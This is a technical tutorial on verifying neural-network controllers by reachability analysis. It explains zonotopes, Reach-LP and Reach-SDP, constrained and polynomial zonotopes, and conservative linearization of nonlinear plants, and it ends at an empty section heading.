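# Verifying neural-network controllers of nonlinear and hybrid systems with zonotope reachability

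## The closed loop, zonotopes, and the case of linear plants

A neural network control system is a physical system, called the plant, that takes its control input from a neural network. The plant may be a drone, a car or a robot arm, and differential or difference equations describe how it moves. Networks are used as controllers because reinforcement learning produces controllers in this form, and because a network can imitate a good but slow controller with far less computation. The slow controller is usually model predictive control, which solves an optimisation problem at every step. Neither kind of training guarantees safety. A small change in the input can change a network's output greatly, and Hu, Fazlyab and colleagues (2020) add in *Reach-SDP* that feedback makes this worse, because a small perturbation inside the loop can greatly change the system's behaviour over time.

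Reachability analysis computes a set that contains every state the system can reach from a given set of starting states, and checks that set against the safety requirement. If the set satisfies the requirement, so does every run from those starting states, including runs that were never simulated.

### The sampled loop and its requirements

The network acts at regular instants. At each one it reads the state x and computes the input u = π(x), where π stands for the whole network, and the actuators hold that value for one control period, until the next reading. Within a period the plant therefore runs under a constant input. If the plant is linear, its motion over one period has an exact formula: the new state is a fixed matrix A times the old state plus a fixed matrix B times the held input. The loop then reduces to a difference equation,

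x(t+1) = A x(t) + B π(x(t)),

where t counts control periods. Most of the work on linear plants starts from this line. The convenience has a price, since a statement about x(0), x(1), x(2) and so on leaves out the states in between. A proof that a car is clear of a post at every sampling instant does not exclude that it clips the post halfway through a period. Continuous-time methods close this gap by enclosing whole time intervals.

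The reachable set R(t) contains every state the system can be in at step t. R(0) is the set of initial states, and each R(t+1) is the image of R(t) under the closed loop. Requirements on the system are then conditions on these sets. To avoid an obstacle, R(t) must not intersect the obstacle's set at any step up to the horizon N. To reach a goal, R(N) must lie inside the goal set. Hu and colleagues check the two together, which they call a reach-avoid property. A third common requirement is to stay inside a safe set, which is equivalent to avoiding everything outside it. Jafarpour, Harapanahalli and Coogan state safety in that form in *Interval Reachability of Nonlinear Dynamical Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (2023).

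Simulation cannot prove any of these. A run covers one initial state out of infinitely many, and sampled trajectories can miss reachable states (Everett, Habibi and How, 2021, *Efficient Reachability Analysis of Closed-Loop Systems with Neural Network Controllers*). Simulation can falsify a requirement, however, since a single run that hits the obstacle is enough. The exact reachable set R(t) would settle the question either way, but computing it is generally intractable with a network in the loop. The methods therefore compute an enclosure, a set that provably contains R(t) and may contain more. If the enclosure misses the obstacle, so does R(t). If it touches the obstacle, the result is "unknown", because the overlap may consist entirely of states that no run visits.

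A small test by Everett and colleagues shows how much this matters. The plant was a double integrator, which is a mass on a line with position and velocity as states and a force as input. The controller was a network with two hidden layers of five neurons each, trained on 2,420 examples to imitate a model predictive controller. The requirement was to avoid all positions of 0.35 or more and reach the square within 0.25 of the origin in both coordinates, over a horizon of five steps. Of four analyses of this same system, three proved the requirement and the one with the loosest enclosure did not.

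### Zonotopes

An enclosure needs a data format. Boxes are cheap, but they fit badly as soon as the dynamics tilt or shear the set. General polytopes fit well and become expensive in higher dimensions. Zonotopes sit in between. A zonotope consists of a centre c and a list of vectors g₁, …, gₚ, its generators, and contains all points

c + β₁g₁ + … + βₚgₚ, with every factor βᵢ between −1 and 1.

Sweeping the point c back and forth along g₁ traces a segment, sweeping that segment along g₂ traces a parallelogram, and each further generator extends the shape in one more direction. The resulting zonotope is always convex and symmetric about its centre c. A box is the special case with one generator along each axis.

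One step of a linear plant with an uncertain input is a linear map followed by a Minkowski sum. Multiplying every point of a zonotope by a matrix M gives the zonotope with centre Mc and generators Mg₁, …, Mgₚ, which follows from multiplying out the formula above. The Minkowski sum of two sets is the set of all sums of a point from one and a point from the other. For two zonotopes, we add the centres and join the generator lists. Both results are exact, and computing them takes a matrix product and a concatenation.

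Checking a requirement takes just as little computation and needs no optimiser. The largest value of a linear function d·x over a zonotope is d·c + |d·g₁| + … + |d·gₚ|, because each factor can independently take either sign. In CORA, a MATLAB toolbox for reachability analysis, the map, the sum and the reduction explained below are called mtimes, plus and reduce. Althoff, Kochdumper and colleagues list them among the set operations in the *Manual* for version v2026.

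For example, suppose a cart has position p and velocity v. The starting set has centre (1, 0) and generators (0.1, 0) and (0, 0.1), so position and velocity are each uncertain by 0.1. The matrix has rows (1, 0.1) and (0, 1), so in one time step the position grows by a tenth of the velocity. An unknown push changes the velocity by at most 0.05 either way, so the input set is {0} × [−0.05, 0.05], a zonotope with centre zero and the single generator (0, 0.05).

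- The map leaves the centre at (1, 0) and the first generator at (0.1, 0). It turns the second generator into (0.01, 0.1), since an initial velocity now also shows up as displacement.
- The Minkowski sum appends (0, 0.05).

The new set has centre (1, 0) and generators (0.1, 0), (0.01, 0.1) and (0, 0.05). Adding the generators' absolute values in each coordinate gives 0.11 for the position and 0.15 for the velocity, so the bounds are [0.89, 1.11] × [−0.15, 0.15].

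The step increases the number of generators from two to three. After a hundred steps the cart's set has 102 generators, even though it is only two-dimensional. In general, each step adds as many generators as the input set has, and each later step must multiply all of them by the matrix. Memory therefore grows linearly with the number of steps, and total work grows quadratically.

Order reduction keeps the number of generators from growing by replacing the zonotope with a slightly larger one that has fewer generators. The order is the number of generators divided by the dimension. A simple version keeps the long generators and replaces the many short ones with a box around their sum, which needs only one generator per axis.

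Suppose the swap replaces the cart's whole set with a box. The box with generators (0.11, 0) and (0, 0.15) has the same bounds in each coordinate, and its area is only about 6 percent larger, 0.066 instead of 0.062. But because it drops the dependency between position and velocity, it contains the corner with position 1.11 and velocity −0.15, which no run can reach. A position of 1.11 requires an initial velocity of +0.1, and the push can lower that velocity only to 0.05. If p − v must stay below 1.25, the zonotope proves the requirement with a maximum of 1.24, but the box fails to prove it because its maximum is 1.26. Every later step also propagates the extra states as if they were reachable. A low order therefore saves time but can make a proof fail. The section "Setting up a run in CORA" covers how to pick the order.

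This scheme needs little change for continuous time. *A Reachability Algorithm*, part of the documentation of JuliaReach's set-computation package for the Julia language, implements Girard's 2005 zonotope method for plants of the form x′ = Ax + u. For a chosen step size, the algorithm returns a sequence of sets that covers every trajectory up to the final time, including between grid points. The first set needs the most care because it must contain the starting set, its image one step later, and the curved paths between them. The method encloses both end sets in a single zonotope and enlarges it by a margin proven to be sufficient. Each later set follows from the previous one by a linear map and a Minkowski sum.

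These methods scale well. In *Reachability Analysis of Linear Systems with Uncertain Parameters and Inputs*, Althoff, Stursberg and Buss computed zonotope enclosures in up to 100 dimensions within a few seconds, even though the entries of the system matrices were known only to within an interval. *Reachability Analysis of Large Linear Systems with Uncertain Inputs* (2017) reports that zonotopes and related techniques are practical for up to several hundred state variables. It also describes a method that combines simulations by superposition and has in some cases handled up to a billion variables, but that method cannot treat inputs that vary arbitrarily over time, such as unknown disturbances.

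### The network's output is not a disturbance

The obvious way to handle a neural controller with these tools is sound but nearly useless. It encloses the network's outputs over the current state set and feeds the result to the plant as an uncertain input.

For a plant with one state, x(t+1) = x(t) + π(x(t)), a network whose output lies between −0.5x − 0.1 and −0.5x + 0.1 is a good controller because it roughly halves the state at every step. If x starts between −1 and 1, the output lies between −0.6 and 0.6. Adding that interval to the state interval puts the next state between −1.6 and 1.6, a larger range than the initial one. This calculation allows the state to be 1 while the output is +0.6, although at x = 1 the output is at most −0.4. Substituting the network's bounds into the plant equation before applying the range of x puts the next state between 0.5x − 0.1 and 0.5x + 0.1, and hence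 between −0.6 and 0.6. After ten steps, with the same bounds on the network throughout, the first calculation gives a range of ±69 and the second ±0.2.

The first calculation discards the dependency between state and input. According to Jafarpour and colleagues, it is well known that plugging a network verifier directly into an existing reachability tool can give overly conservative sets. The three methods below all analyse the network and plant together, but they differ in how much of the dependency they keep and in the drawbacks of keeping it.

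### Bounds by linear programming

Reach-LP needs the least computation of the three and generalises the substitution just made. Everett, Habibi and colleagues (2021) present it in *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops*, the journal version of the conference paper on the double integrator. It first uses CROWN, an off-the-shelf network verifier, to compute two affine functions of the state that bound the network's output from below and above everywhere on the current set ("Enclosing the output of the neural network" explains how such bounds arise).

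Now fix a direction a and ask how large a·x(t+1) can become. By the plant equation it equals aA x plus aB π(x). Each component of the input enters with its own weight, an entry of the row vector aB. Where the weight is positive, the worst case is the upper bound on that component; where it is negative, the worst case is the lower bound. Once this selection is made, the whole expression is linear in x:

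a·x(t+1) ≤ m·x + n, with m = a(A + BK),

where K holds the selected slopes and n the constants. The state appears once, in m·x, so the controller's reaction and the plant's own motion can cancel as they do in reality. Maximising a linear function over a polytope is a linear program, a kind of problem that solvers handle fast and to the global optimum. A second program gives the bound on the other side. With the coordinate axes as directions the next set is a box, and more directions give a polytope with more facets and a tighter fit, at a cost that grows linearly with their number.

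If the current set is a box, the linear program is unnecessary. The maximum is m times the centre plus the sum of each |mᵢ| times the corresponding half-width, which is the zonotope formula above. The method handles bounded sensor noise and bounded plant disturbances by adding their worst case to the constant n.

Everett and colleagues also run the analysis backwards, from a target set to the states that lead into it. When the target is a goal, every state in the computed set must be certain to reach it, so the computed set has to lie inside the true one rather than contain it, as in forward analysis.

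### Bounds by semidefinite programming

The affine bounds of Reach-LP discard much of the information about what happens inside the network. Reach-SDP, the earlier method of Hu and colleagues, keeps more of it. For a neuron with the ReLU activation, which outputs y = max(0, z) for an input z, three conditions describe the relation between z and y exactly: y ≥ z, y ≥ 0 and y² = zy. Hu and colleagues multiply such conditions by adjustable weights and add them up over all neurons, together with further conditions that link pairs of neurons (the outputs of two ReLUs never differ by more than their inputs do). The sum is one quadratic inequality that every evaluation of the network satisfies, for any admissible choice of the weights.

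The current state set and the candidate for the next one also become quadratic inequalities. Their expressions and the network's all use the same long vector, which contains the state, the outputs of all neurons and the constant 1. On every real run, the expressions for the current set and the network are at least zero. If the matrices of all three expressions add up to a matrix without positive eigenvalues, the expression for the candidate set must be at most zero, which means that the next state lies in that set. A semidefinite program, an optimisation problem with eigenvalue conditions of this type, searches for the weights that make the candidate set as small as possible.

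The candidate can be an ellipsoid or a polytope whose facet directions the user fixes beforehand. Well-chosen directions give very tight sets, according to Hu and colleagues, but they can be prohibitively hard to find in higher dimensions, and ellipsoids scale better.

They also handle actuator limits by adding two ReLU layers to the network, which clip the control input to its allowed range. The limits then need no separate theory. The journal version of Reach-LP uses the same method, but its bounds become somewhat looser because it must relax the two new layers as well.

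Reach-SDP is slow for large networks because each neuron lengthens the vector and adds a row and a column to the matrices, and semidefinite solvers slow down steeply as matrices grow. Everett and colleagues compared it with Reach-LP on double-integrator controllers with one to ten hidden layers of five neurons each. Reach-SDP took more than 800 seconds at ten layers, while Reach-LP stayed below 0.75 seconds at every depth.

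Their two papers also compare speed and tightness on the double integrator. They measure tightness by an error equal to the area of the computed set divided by the area of the smallest box around simulated states, minus one, so zero would be a perfect fit to the samples.

| Analysis | Conference: time (s) | Conference: error | Journal: time (s) | Journal: error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network and plant separately, CROWN bounds | – | – | 0.023 | 654,556 |
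| Network and plant separately, simulation-guided interval bounds | – | – | 0.888 | 70,218 |
| Reach-SDP | 20.31 | 206 | 42.57 | 207 |
| Reach-SDP, initial set in 16 pieces | 347.14 | 19.35 | 670.26 | 12 |
| Reach-LP | 0.63 | 848 | 0.017 | 1,590 |
| Reach-LP, initial set in 16 pieces | 9.87 | 19.87 | 0.263 | 34 |

The first two rows show the effect of discarding the dependency. Their results are worse than those of the loosest joint method by a factor of 40 or more, and no tuning elsewhere would make up for that.

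Among the joint methods, the journal paper's main claim is that Reach-LP with splitting is about five times tighter and 150 times faster than Reach-SDP. The table supports this, though it compares a split analysis with an unsplit one. With the same 16 pieces, Reach-SDP is still the tightest, but it takes eleven minutes for a plant with two states. Much of the journal version's speed comes from replacing the solver with the closed formula for boxes. It is less clear why Reach-LP's error rises from 848 to 1,590 between the two versions, so these ratios are best taken as orders of magnitude.

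An analysis with an error in the hundreds can still prove a requirement. In the reach-avoid test described earlier, Reach-SDP did so with an error of 206, while Reach-LP failed with an error of 848. A good controller drives all runs towards the same point, so the true set becomes tiny and even a modest absolute margin gives a huge ratio. The samples also lie inside the true set, so the computed error is, if anything, an overestimate.

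Splitting worked for Reach-LP here because the system has only two states. Sixteen pieces give four per axis in two dimensions, but four per axis in six dimensions means 4,096 pieces, each with its own analysis. Reach-LP without splitting can still handle systems with more than two states. Everett and colleagues used it to enclose twelve steps, or 1.2 seconds of flight, of a six-state quadrotor controlled by a network with two hidden layers of 32 neurons. This took 4.89 seconds, with and without noise. The journal version adds a system with 270 states.

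Quadrotors are not linear, but the quadrotor model becomes linear when the tangents of pitch and roll, rather than the angles themselves, serve as control inputs. Everett and colleagues then discretise the model by Euler's method, which replaces the motion over each step with a straight line, and their enclosures include no term for the resulting error. The proof therefore holds for the discretised model, but this does not settle whether it carries over to the continuous one. The conference paper lists a natural treatment of continuous time as an open problem.

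### Exact sets with constrained zonotopes

For a linear plant and a ReLU network, reachable sets can in principle be computed exactly. A ReLU network is piecewise linear. Within a region where each neuron stays either active (its input is positive and passes through) or inactive (its output is zero), the whole closed loop is an affine map, and the image of a zonotope under an affine map is exactly a zonotope. The state set must therefore be cut along the boundaries of these regions, but ordinary zonotopes cannot generally represent the resulting pieces, because a cut zonotope is usually no longer symmetric.

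*Safety Verification of Neural Feedback Systems Based on Constrained Zonotopes* (Zhang and Xu, 2022) uses constrained zonotopes, which are zonotopes whose factors must also satisfy a system of linear equations. They can represent any convex polytope. Linear maps and Minkowski sums stay exact, and intersections become exact too. Intersecting a constrained zonotope with a half-space gives another constrained zonotope with one more factor and one more equation.

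The algorithm goes through the network neuron by neuron. If a neuron's input is positive on the whole set, the algorithm leaves the set unchanged. If the input is negative on the whole set, the algorithm sets that neuron's coordinate to zero. If the input takes both signs, the algorithm splits the set where the input is zero, leaves the positive part unchanged and sets the coordinate to zero on the negative part. The output is a union of constrained zonotopes, one for each combination of active and inactive neurons that occurs.

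Each output piece still carries the factors of the state set it came from, and Zhang and Xu preserve this link when they combine the controller with the plant. They add the generator matrices of the plant's term and the controller's term column by column, so each factor still affects both the state and the input. A Minkowski sum would instead append one generator list to the other and treat the factors as unrelated. In the scalar example, with the network taken as exactly −0.5x, the state has generator 1 and the input has generator −0.5. Adding the columns gives the correct half-width of 0.5, while appending them gives 1.5.

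Exact analysis requires a lot of computation because the number of pieces can grow exponentially with the number of neurons and layers. In the worst case, it doubles with every neuron whose input range straddles zero. The controller with ten neurons could yield 1,024 pieces after one step, and each piece enters the network again at the next. This is a crude upper limit, since a small piece straddles few boundaries. Each cut adds only one factor and one equation to a piece's description, so the descriptions grow far more slowly than the number of pieces.

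Zhang and Xu avoid this problem by giving up exactness. Over the input range of each straddling neuron, they replace the ReLU curve with a triangle that contains it, so the output stays a single constrained zonotope. Each such neuron adds four factors and three equations, so the ten-neuron controller adds at most 40 factors and 30 equations per step. Order reduction can limit this growth. The avoidance test takes more computation than with ordinary zonotopes, because checking whether the enclosure misses the obstacle means checking whether a constrained zonotope is empty, which requires solving a linear program.

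### Where linearity ends

These methods cover narrower classes of plants than their titles suggest. Reach-SDP handles discrete-time linear plants with possibly time-varying matrices, input limits and no noise. Reach-LP handles the same plants with bounded noise. Its journal version admits polynomial terms in the state, but the maximisation over the current set is then no longer a linear program, so Everett and colleagues use a semidefinite relaxation, a kind of computation Reach-LP was designed to avoid. Zhang and Xu extend their method to plants with a twice differentiable state term and a linear input term, but they get exact sets only for linear plants. Jafarpour and colleagues treat nonlinear plants in continuous time and enclose the reachable sets in boxes by simulating one auxiliary system with twice as many states. When applied to a linear plant and discretised finely enough, one variant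 of their method reproduces the closed-form boxes of Reach-LP exactly.

The first operation on the list generally fails for a nonlinear plant, because linear maps send zonotopes to zonotopes but nonlinear maps usually don't. Suppose a plant sends (p, q) to (p, q + p²), and the current set is the segment with q = 0 and p between −1 and 1. The image is an arc of a parabola, which is neither convex nor symmetric about a centre. The arc has zero area, but the tightest box around it has area 2.

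We can still use zonotopes if we replace p² with a linear approximation and add a generator to cover the error. On the whole segment, p² lies within 0.5 of the constant 0.5, so the extra generator is (0, 0.5). On the right half alone, where p is between 0 and 1, p² lies within 0.125 of the line p − 0.125, so halving the set cuts the error bound to a quarter. Althoff, Stursberg and Buss generalise this method in *Reachability Analysis of Nonlinear Systems with Uncertain Parameters using Conservative Linearization*. They linearise the plant around the current set, bound the remainder, add the bound as an uncertain input, and split the set to limit the error. Polynomial zonotopes instead store p² as a separate term, which leaves no error for this arc.

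## Enclosing the motion of a nonlinear plant

We could bound the error of a linear approximation to the parabola because we knew in advance which set to bound it on. For a plant with a differential equation x′ = f(x, u), we don't know this set in advance, because the error depends on where the state goes during a time step, which in turn depends on the error. Conservative linearization handles this circular dependence by guessing the error and then checking the guess. Conservative polynomialization, a later method, also keeps the quadratic terms of f. This makes the error much smaller but requires a more complicated set representation than zonotopes.

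Both methods divide time into short steps of length r, often several per control period, and compute two sets for each step. One contains every state the plant can reach at the end of the step, and the next step starts from it. The other contains every state the plant can reach during the step. Althoff (2013), in *Reachability Analysis of Nonlinear Systems using Conservative Polynomialization and Non-Convex Sets*, notes that accuracy depends mostly on the end sets. An end set that is too large makes all later sets too large, whereas a loose set for the whole step only loosens the error bound somewhat.

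### Conservative linearization

Put the state and the input into one vector z = (x, u) and choose an expansion point z*. By Taylor's theorem, each component of f satisfies

fᵢ(z) = fᵢ(z*) + ∇fᵢ(z*)·(z − z*) + Lᵢ, with Lᵢ = ½ (z − z*)ᵀ Jᵢ(ξ) (z − z*).

Here Jᵢ is the matrix of second derivatives of fᵢ, and ξ is some point on the line segment between z* and z. The last term, Lᵢ, is the Lagrange remainder. The equation is exact, and the only unknown is the position of ξ. Since ξ lies in every convex set that contains both z* and z, a bound on the second derivatives over such a set also bounds the remainder.

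Suppose a zonotope with centre c and generators g₁, …, gₚ contains all values of z. Then no component of z − z* is larger in size than the same component of γ = |c − z*| + |g₁| + … + |gₚ|. Althoff and colleagues evaluate the second derivatives with interval arithmetic, which computes with ranges instead of numbers, and collect the largest absolute values in a matrix Mᵢ. This gives the bound

|Lᵢ| ≤ ½ γᵀ Mᵢ γ.

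The vector γ is smallest for z* = c, so the best expansion point is the centre of the set. This set covers the whole time step, and its centre is still unknown when the method linearises. Althoff and colleagues therefore expand around the current centre moved half a time step along the flow, c + (r/2) f(c).

Each equation gets its own error bound. According to Althoff and colleagues, an earlier method by Han and Krogh applied the largest error to every equation. In a pendulum model, the derivative of the angle is the angular velocity. This equation is linear and has no error, so applying the largest error to it would be needlessly conservative.

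One time step then goes as follows.

1. Linearise f at z*. The plant becomes x′ = A(x − x*) + B(u − u*) + f(z*) + L, with L still unknown.
2. Compute the reachable set of the linear part alone, both at the end of the step and over the whole step, with the zonotope method for linear plants.
3. Guess an error set L̄ and add it as an extra input that may take any value in L̄ at any moment. Because the plant is now linear, the effect of this input is a separate set, and a Minkowski sum adds it to the set from item 2.
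4. Bound the Lagrange remainder over the resulting enclosure of the whole time step. Call the bound L.
5. If L does not lie inside the guess L̄, enlarge L̄ and go back to item 3.
6. If it does, compute the final sets with L as the extra input, since L is the tighter of the two.

The check in item 5 proves that the guess is valid. Every run starts inside the enclosure. While a run stays there, its true error lies in L and therefore in L̄. A run with errors in L̄ cannot leave, because the enclosure contains every motion of the linear plant under such errors.

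Althoff describes this loop for the CORA toolbox in *Build Your Own Reachability Analyzer with CORA*. Kochdumper and Althoff (2019), in *Sparse Polynomial Zonotopes*, start it from the error set of the previous time step, and on their benchmarks it needed one to three rounds. However, the loop may never succeed. A larger guess gives a larger enclosure and therefore a larger remainder, so the remainder can keep exceeding the guess however often the guess is enlarged. After several failed enlargements, CORA splits the set and continues with the pieces.

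The original 2008 version had no enlargement. Instead, the user set a vector θ that limits how fast the error may widen the set. Althoff and colleagues convert θ into a largest admissible error, which for short time steps is close to θ itself, and split the set as soon as the remainder bound exceeds it. They split a zonotope along one generator g, forming two zonotopes with centres c − g/2 and c + g/2, each with g/2 in place of g. Together the two pieces cover exactly the original set, but they overlap in the whole zonotope without g, so splitting achieves little when g is one of many generators. Reducing the order first makes the split more effective but slightly enlarges the set. The algorithm chooses g by trying each generator and comparing the remainder bounds of the resulting halves. It also discards pieces that earlier sets already cover, which matters for plants that run in cycles.

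Another way to organise the error is to enclose the dynamics in a linear term plus the Minkowski sum of two convex sets, as Rungger and Zamani do in *Accurate reachability analysis of uncertain nonlinear systems*.

### How large the error is for a pendulum

Let x be the angle of a pendulum, measured from the upright position, and suppose that its angular acceleration contains the term 2 sin(x). The current set allows angles between 1 and 1.175, so the centre is 1.0875 and the radius 0.0875. The second derivative of the term is −2 sin(x), which is at most 1.845 in size on this interval. The remainder is therefore at most

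½ · 1.845 · 0.0875² ≈ 0.0071.

This bound is close to the largest actual gap between the sine curve and its tangent on the interval, which is about 0.0069. But the curve lies below the tangent everywhere on the interval, so the remainder is never positive. Because the algorithm bounds only the remainder's absolute value, it adds an error between −0.0071 and +0.0071, a range twice as wide as necessary.

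If the radius doubles around the same centre, the bound rises to about 0.029. Squaring the radius makes the bound four times larger, and the second derivative increases it slightly more because the interval now includes angles with a larger sine.

Now keep the quadratic term as part of the approximation. The remainder then contains the third derivative, −2 cos(x), which is at most 1.081 in size, and the bound becomes

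⅙ · 1.081 · 0.0875³ ≈ 0.00012.

The new bound is almost 60 times smaller than the linear bound. This advantage shrinks as the set grows, because the new bound grows with the cube of the radius. At double the radius, the new bound is about 0.0011, only 27 times smaller than the linear bound.

The real algorithm has larger errors than these because it bounds the remainder over every state reached during the time step, not just over the starting interval. If the angle can grow by another 0.01 within the step, the interval becomes [1, 1.185] and the linear bound rises from 0.0071 to 0.0079.

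### Keeping the quadratic terms

Conservative polynomialization expands f to second order and bounds the third-order remainder. Let d = x − x* be the distance of the state from the expansion point, and leave out the control input for brevity. The plant becomes

d′ = w + A d + ½ D(d, d) + L,

where w = f(x*), D(d, d) stands for the quadratic terms with their second derivatives, and L is now much smaller.

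A linear differential equation has an explicit solution, but this one in general has none. Althoff gets around this by treating the quadratic terms as an input to the linear plant. He divides this input into its value at the start of the time step and its change since then. The starting value stays constant during the step, so its effect has an exact formula, and the state at the end of the step is

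d(r) = e^(Ar) d(0) + Γ(r) · (w + ½ D(d(0), d(0))) + error,

where Γ(r) is the integral of the matrix exponential e^(As) for s from 0 to r. The error term covers the change of the quadratic terms within the step and the third-order remainder. The guess-and-enlarge loop supplies the enclosure of the whole step on which both are bounded.

Shorter time steps alone cannot make up for a set that is too large for a second-order expansion. Althoff notes that the error term becomes small for short steps, however large the starting set is. That holds for a single step, but the errors add up over a fixed time span. Halving the step length doubles the number of steps. It cuts the error from the changing quadratic terms to about a quarter per step, so the total from these terms roughly halves. The error from the remainder only halves per step, so its total stays about the same. "Setting up a run in CORA"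 discusses the choice of time step further.

The quadratic term D(d(0), d(0)) bends the set. Immediately enclosing the result in a zonotope would lose much of the precision gained from the second-order expansion, so the method needs sets that can also be curved.

### Polynomial zonotopes

A polynomial zonotope contains all points

c + Σᵢ α₁^E(1,i) · α₂^E(2,i) · … · αₚ^E(p,i) · gᵢ + Σⱼ βⱼ hⱼ,

with every factor αₖ and βⱼ between −1 and 1. Its parts are:

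- the centre c, which need not be in the middle of the set, since the set need not be symmetric;
- the dependent generators gᵢ, each scaled by a product of powers of the factors α₁, …, αₚ;
- the exponent matrix E, which has one row per factor αₖ and one column per dependent generator, and whose entries are the powers;
- the independent generators hⱼ, each scaled by its own factor βⱼ, as in an ordinary zonotope.

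The format stores dependency by letting each α occur in several terms, so changing one α can move the point along several generators at once. Kochdumper and Althoff store the centre as a dependent generator whose exponents are all zero, so it needs no separate entry.

One of their examples has centre (4, 4), dependent generators (2, 0), (1, 2) and (2, 2), and one independent generator (1, 0). The columns of its exponent matrix are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (3, 1), so the set consists of the points

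(4, 4) + α₁ (2, 0) + α₂ (1, 2) + α₁³α₂ (2, 2) + β₁ (1, 0).

A set with centre (0, 0), generators (1, 0) and (0, 1), a single factor α and exponents 1 and 2 represents the arc of the parabola exactly, as the points (α, α²).

Multiplying a polynomial zonotope by a matrix multiplies the centre and all generators by that matrix and leaves the exponents unchanged. For a quadratic map, suppose a set has the points x = 1 + 0.5α. Then x² = 1 + α + 0.25α², which is again a centre plus generators scaled by powers of α. In general, multiplying the terms of generators gⱼ and gₖ adds their exponents and combines the generators into a new one, which for a quadratic form xᵀQx is gⱼᵀQgₖ. A product of polynomials in the factors is also a polynomial in the factors, so the result is always a polynomial zonotope, and we can apply any polynomial map by repeating the operation. An ordinary zonotope cannot represent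 one factor as the square of another, so its image under a quadratic map is generally not a zonotope.

This exactness applies only to dependent generators. If x = 1 + 0.5α + 0.1β, where β is an independent factor, the square also contains the terms 0.2β, 0.1αβ and 0.01β². To save computing time, Kochdumper and Althoff enclose all terms containing β in a zonotope with new independent factors, which loses the dependence between these three terms.

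The update formula adds the linear and quadratic parts of the same state, so a Minkowski sum would again lose the dependency between them. Kochdumper and Althoff therefore give each factor α a unique number. When two sets share a number, exact addition joins their generator lists, keeps the shared factor and merges terms with equal exponents.

Kochdumper and Althoff illustrate the effect with the plant x′ = −x + x², the starting interval [−1, 1] and one time step of length 1. When the plant is expanded at zero, the next state has the linear part 0.368α and the quadratic part 0.632α². With zonotopes we must replace α² by 0.5 + 0.5β, where β is a new factor, and the sum ranges over [−0.368, 1]. With a polynomial zonotope both parts keep the same α, and the range is [−0.054, 1]. Kochdumper and Althoff describe this as the exact set. It is exact for the sum, but the explicit solution of the differential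 equation shows that the plant reaches all of [−0.225, 1] after one time unit. The error term, which the algorithm adds afterwards, must cover the missing part, and it is large for a step this long.

### Sparse storage and order reduction

The original 2013 format reserves a generator for every possible product of factors up to a fixed degree. With 20 factors, this makes a manageable 230 dependent generators at degree 2 but 30,045,014 at degree 10, even if the set uses only one of them. Kochdumper and Althoff store only the products that occur, as columns of the exponent matrix, so a set with a single product needs a single column. Their format also needs no degree limit, so operations never have to discard terms because their degree is too high.

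Sparse storage doesn't stop the number of generators from growing, however. The quadratic map combines every dependent generator with every other. It can turn 100 dependent generators into as many as 5,050, even after merging equal terms, and a second quadratic map could produce about 4.4 million. The algorithm therefore has to reduce the order after every time step.

Reduction keeps the longest generators, dependent or independent, and encloses the short ones in a box, whose sides become new independent generators. This loses accuracy in two ways. The box is larger than the set it replaces, as with ordinary zonotopes. The replaced terms also no longer vary with the α factors, so every later quadratic map encloses their products in a zonotope instead of computing them exactly. Reduction does help limit the exponents, which could in principle grow without bound, because terms with high exponents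 usually have short generators and are among the first replaced.

Over many steps, independent generators accumulate in this way, and the polynomial zonotope gradually loses its advantage over a zonotope. Kochdumper and Althoff counter this with restructuring, which encloses all independent generators in a parallelepiped with one generator per state variable and gives each new generator its own α factor. This enlarges the set once, but later quadratic maps treat the new generators exactly. Restructuring runs whenever the volume of the box around the independent part exceeds a chosen fraction of the volume of the box around the dependent part. A low threshold can improve accuracy, but a very low one harms it because each restructuring adds error. In their experiments, the threshold was 0.01 for one system and 1 for two others, so no single value seems to suit every plant. Restructuring is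 still part of CORA and has its own section in the v2026 manual by Althoff and colleagues.

Polynomial zonotopes also make it harder to check a requirement, because the largest value of a linear function over the set is the maximum of a polynomial in the α factors rather than a simple sum. This maximum is difficult to find exactly, so Kochdumper and Althoff compute an upper bound, for example with interval arithmetic or Bernstein polynomials. If the bound is loose, the proof can fail even though the set itself is tight enough.

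### Cost in the number of states

Linearization scales well as long as the sets don't have to be split. Althoff and colleagues tested it on a chain of water tanks, in which each tank drains into the next and the water level of the last tank controls the inflow to the first. Computing 100 time steps took 18.1 seconds for 6 tanks and 704 seconds for 30, so the time grew roughly as the number of states to the power 2.3. Uncertain outflow coefficients raised the times to 26.3 and 796 seconds. The hardware dates from 2008, so the growth rate is more relevant here than the absolute times.

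According to Althoff, the computation needed for splitting grows exponentially with the number of variables that contribute to the linearization error. Polynomialization avoids this growth as long as it needs no splits. For a fixed order, each operation in his 2013 version takes at most on the order of n⁵ steps, where n is the number of states. The n⁵ comes from the quadratic map, which evaluates n quadratic forms for on the order of n² pairs of generators, using n² multiplications per form and pair. Kochdumper and Althoff lower this to n⁴ by reusing intermediate products. On a model of a gene regulation network, their method took 6 seconds for 12 states, 20 for 24, 54 for 36 and 122 for 48. These times grew with n to a power of about 2.2, well below the theoretical limit.

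Althoff compared three ways of analysing a strongly nonlinear model of cell ageing with nine states. The initial set was 20 times wider in every coordinate than in an earlier study, and the time span was the same, 0.01 time units.

| Approximation of the plant | Set representation | First split at time | Parallel sets at the end | Computing time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Zonotopes | 0.00009 | 98 | 18,316 |
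| Quadratic | Zonotopes | 0.0050 | 6 | 4,121 |
| Quadratic | Polynomial zonotopes | none | 1 | 1,180 |

The middle row separates the effects of the two improvements. Keeping the quadratic terms made the analysis 4.4 times faster, and the new set representation made it another 3.5 times faster. These speedups came on a model that suited the linear method, since a single variable caused most of the error and nearly all splits went in one direction.

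The very wide starting set favours polynomialization. For a small set that linearization can handle without splits, the quadratic terms add computation, and Althoff recommends his method mainly for problems where linearization would have to split. Of the 1,180 seconds in the last row, 1,121 were spent on interval arithmetic for the third-order remainder. A plant with nine states has up to 9 × 9³ = 6,561 third derivatives, counting repeated ones, and the method must bound each one over the whole set. Althoff attributes much of the time to the MATLAB interval toolbox and expects compiled code to be much faster.

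A drivetrain model with 11 states and mode switches shows the same pattern. Kochdumper and Althoff proved the requirement with all three set representations, but only sparse polynomial zonotopes did not need splitting. The proof took 15 seconds with them, 93 with the older degree-2 format and 221 with zonotopes. The gain was smaller on a spacecraft docking manoeuvre with four states, where their method took 10.1 seconds and CORA with zonotopes took 11.8, though on different computers.

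### Why enclosures blow up

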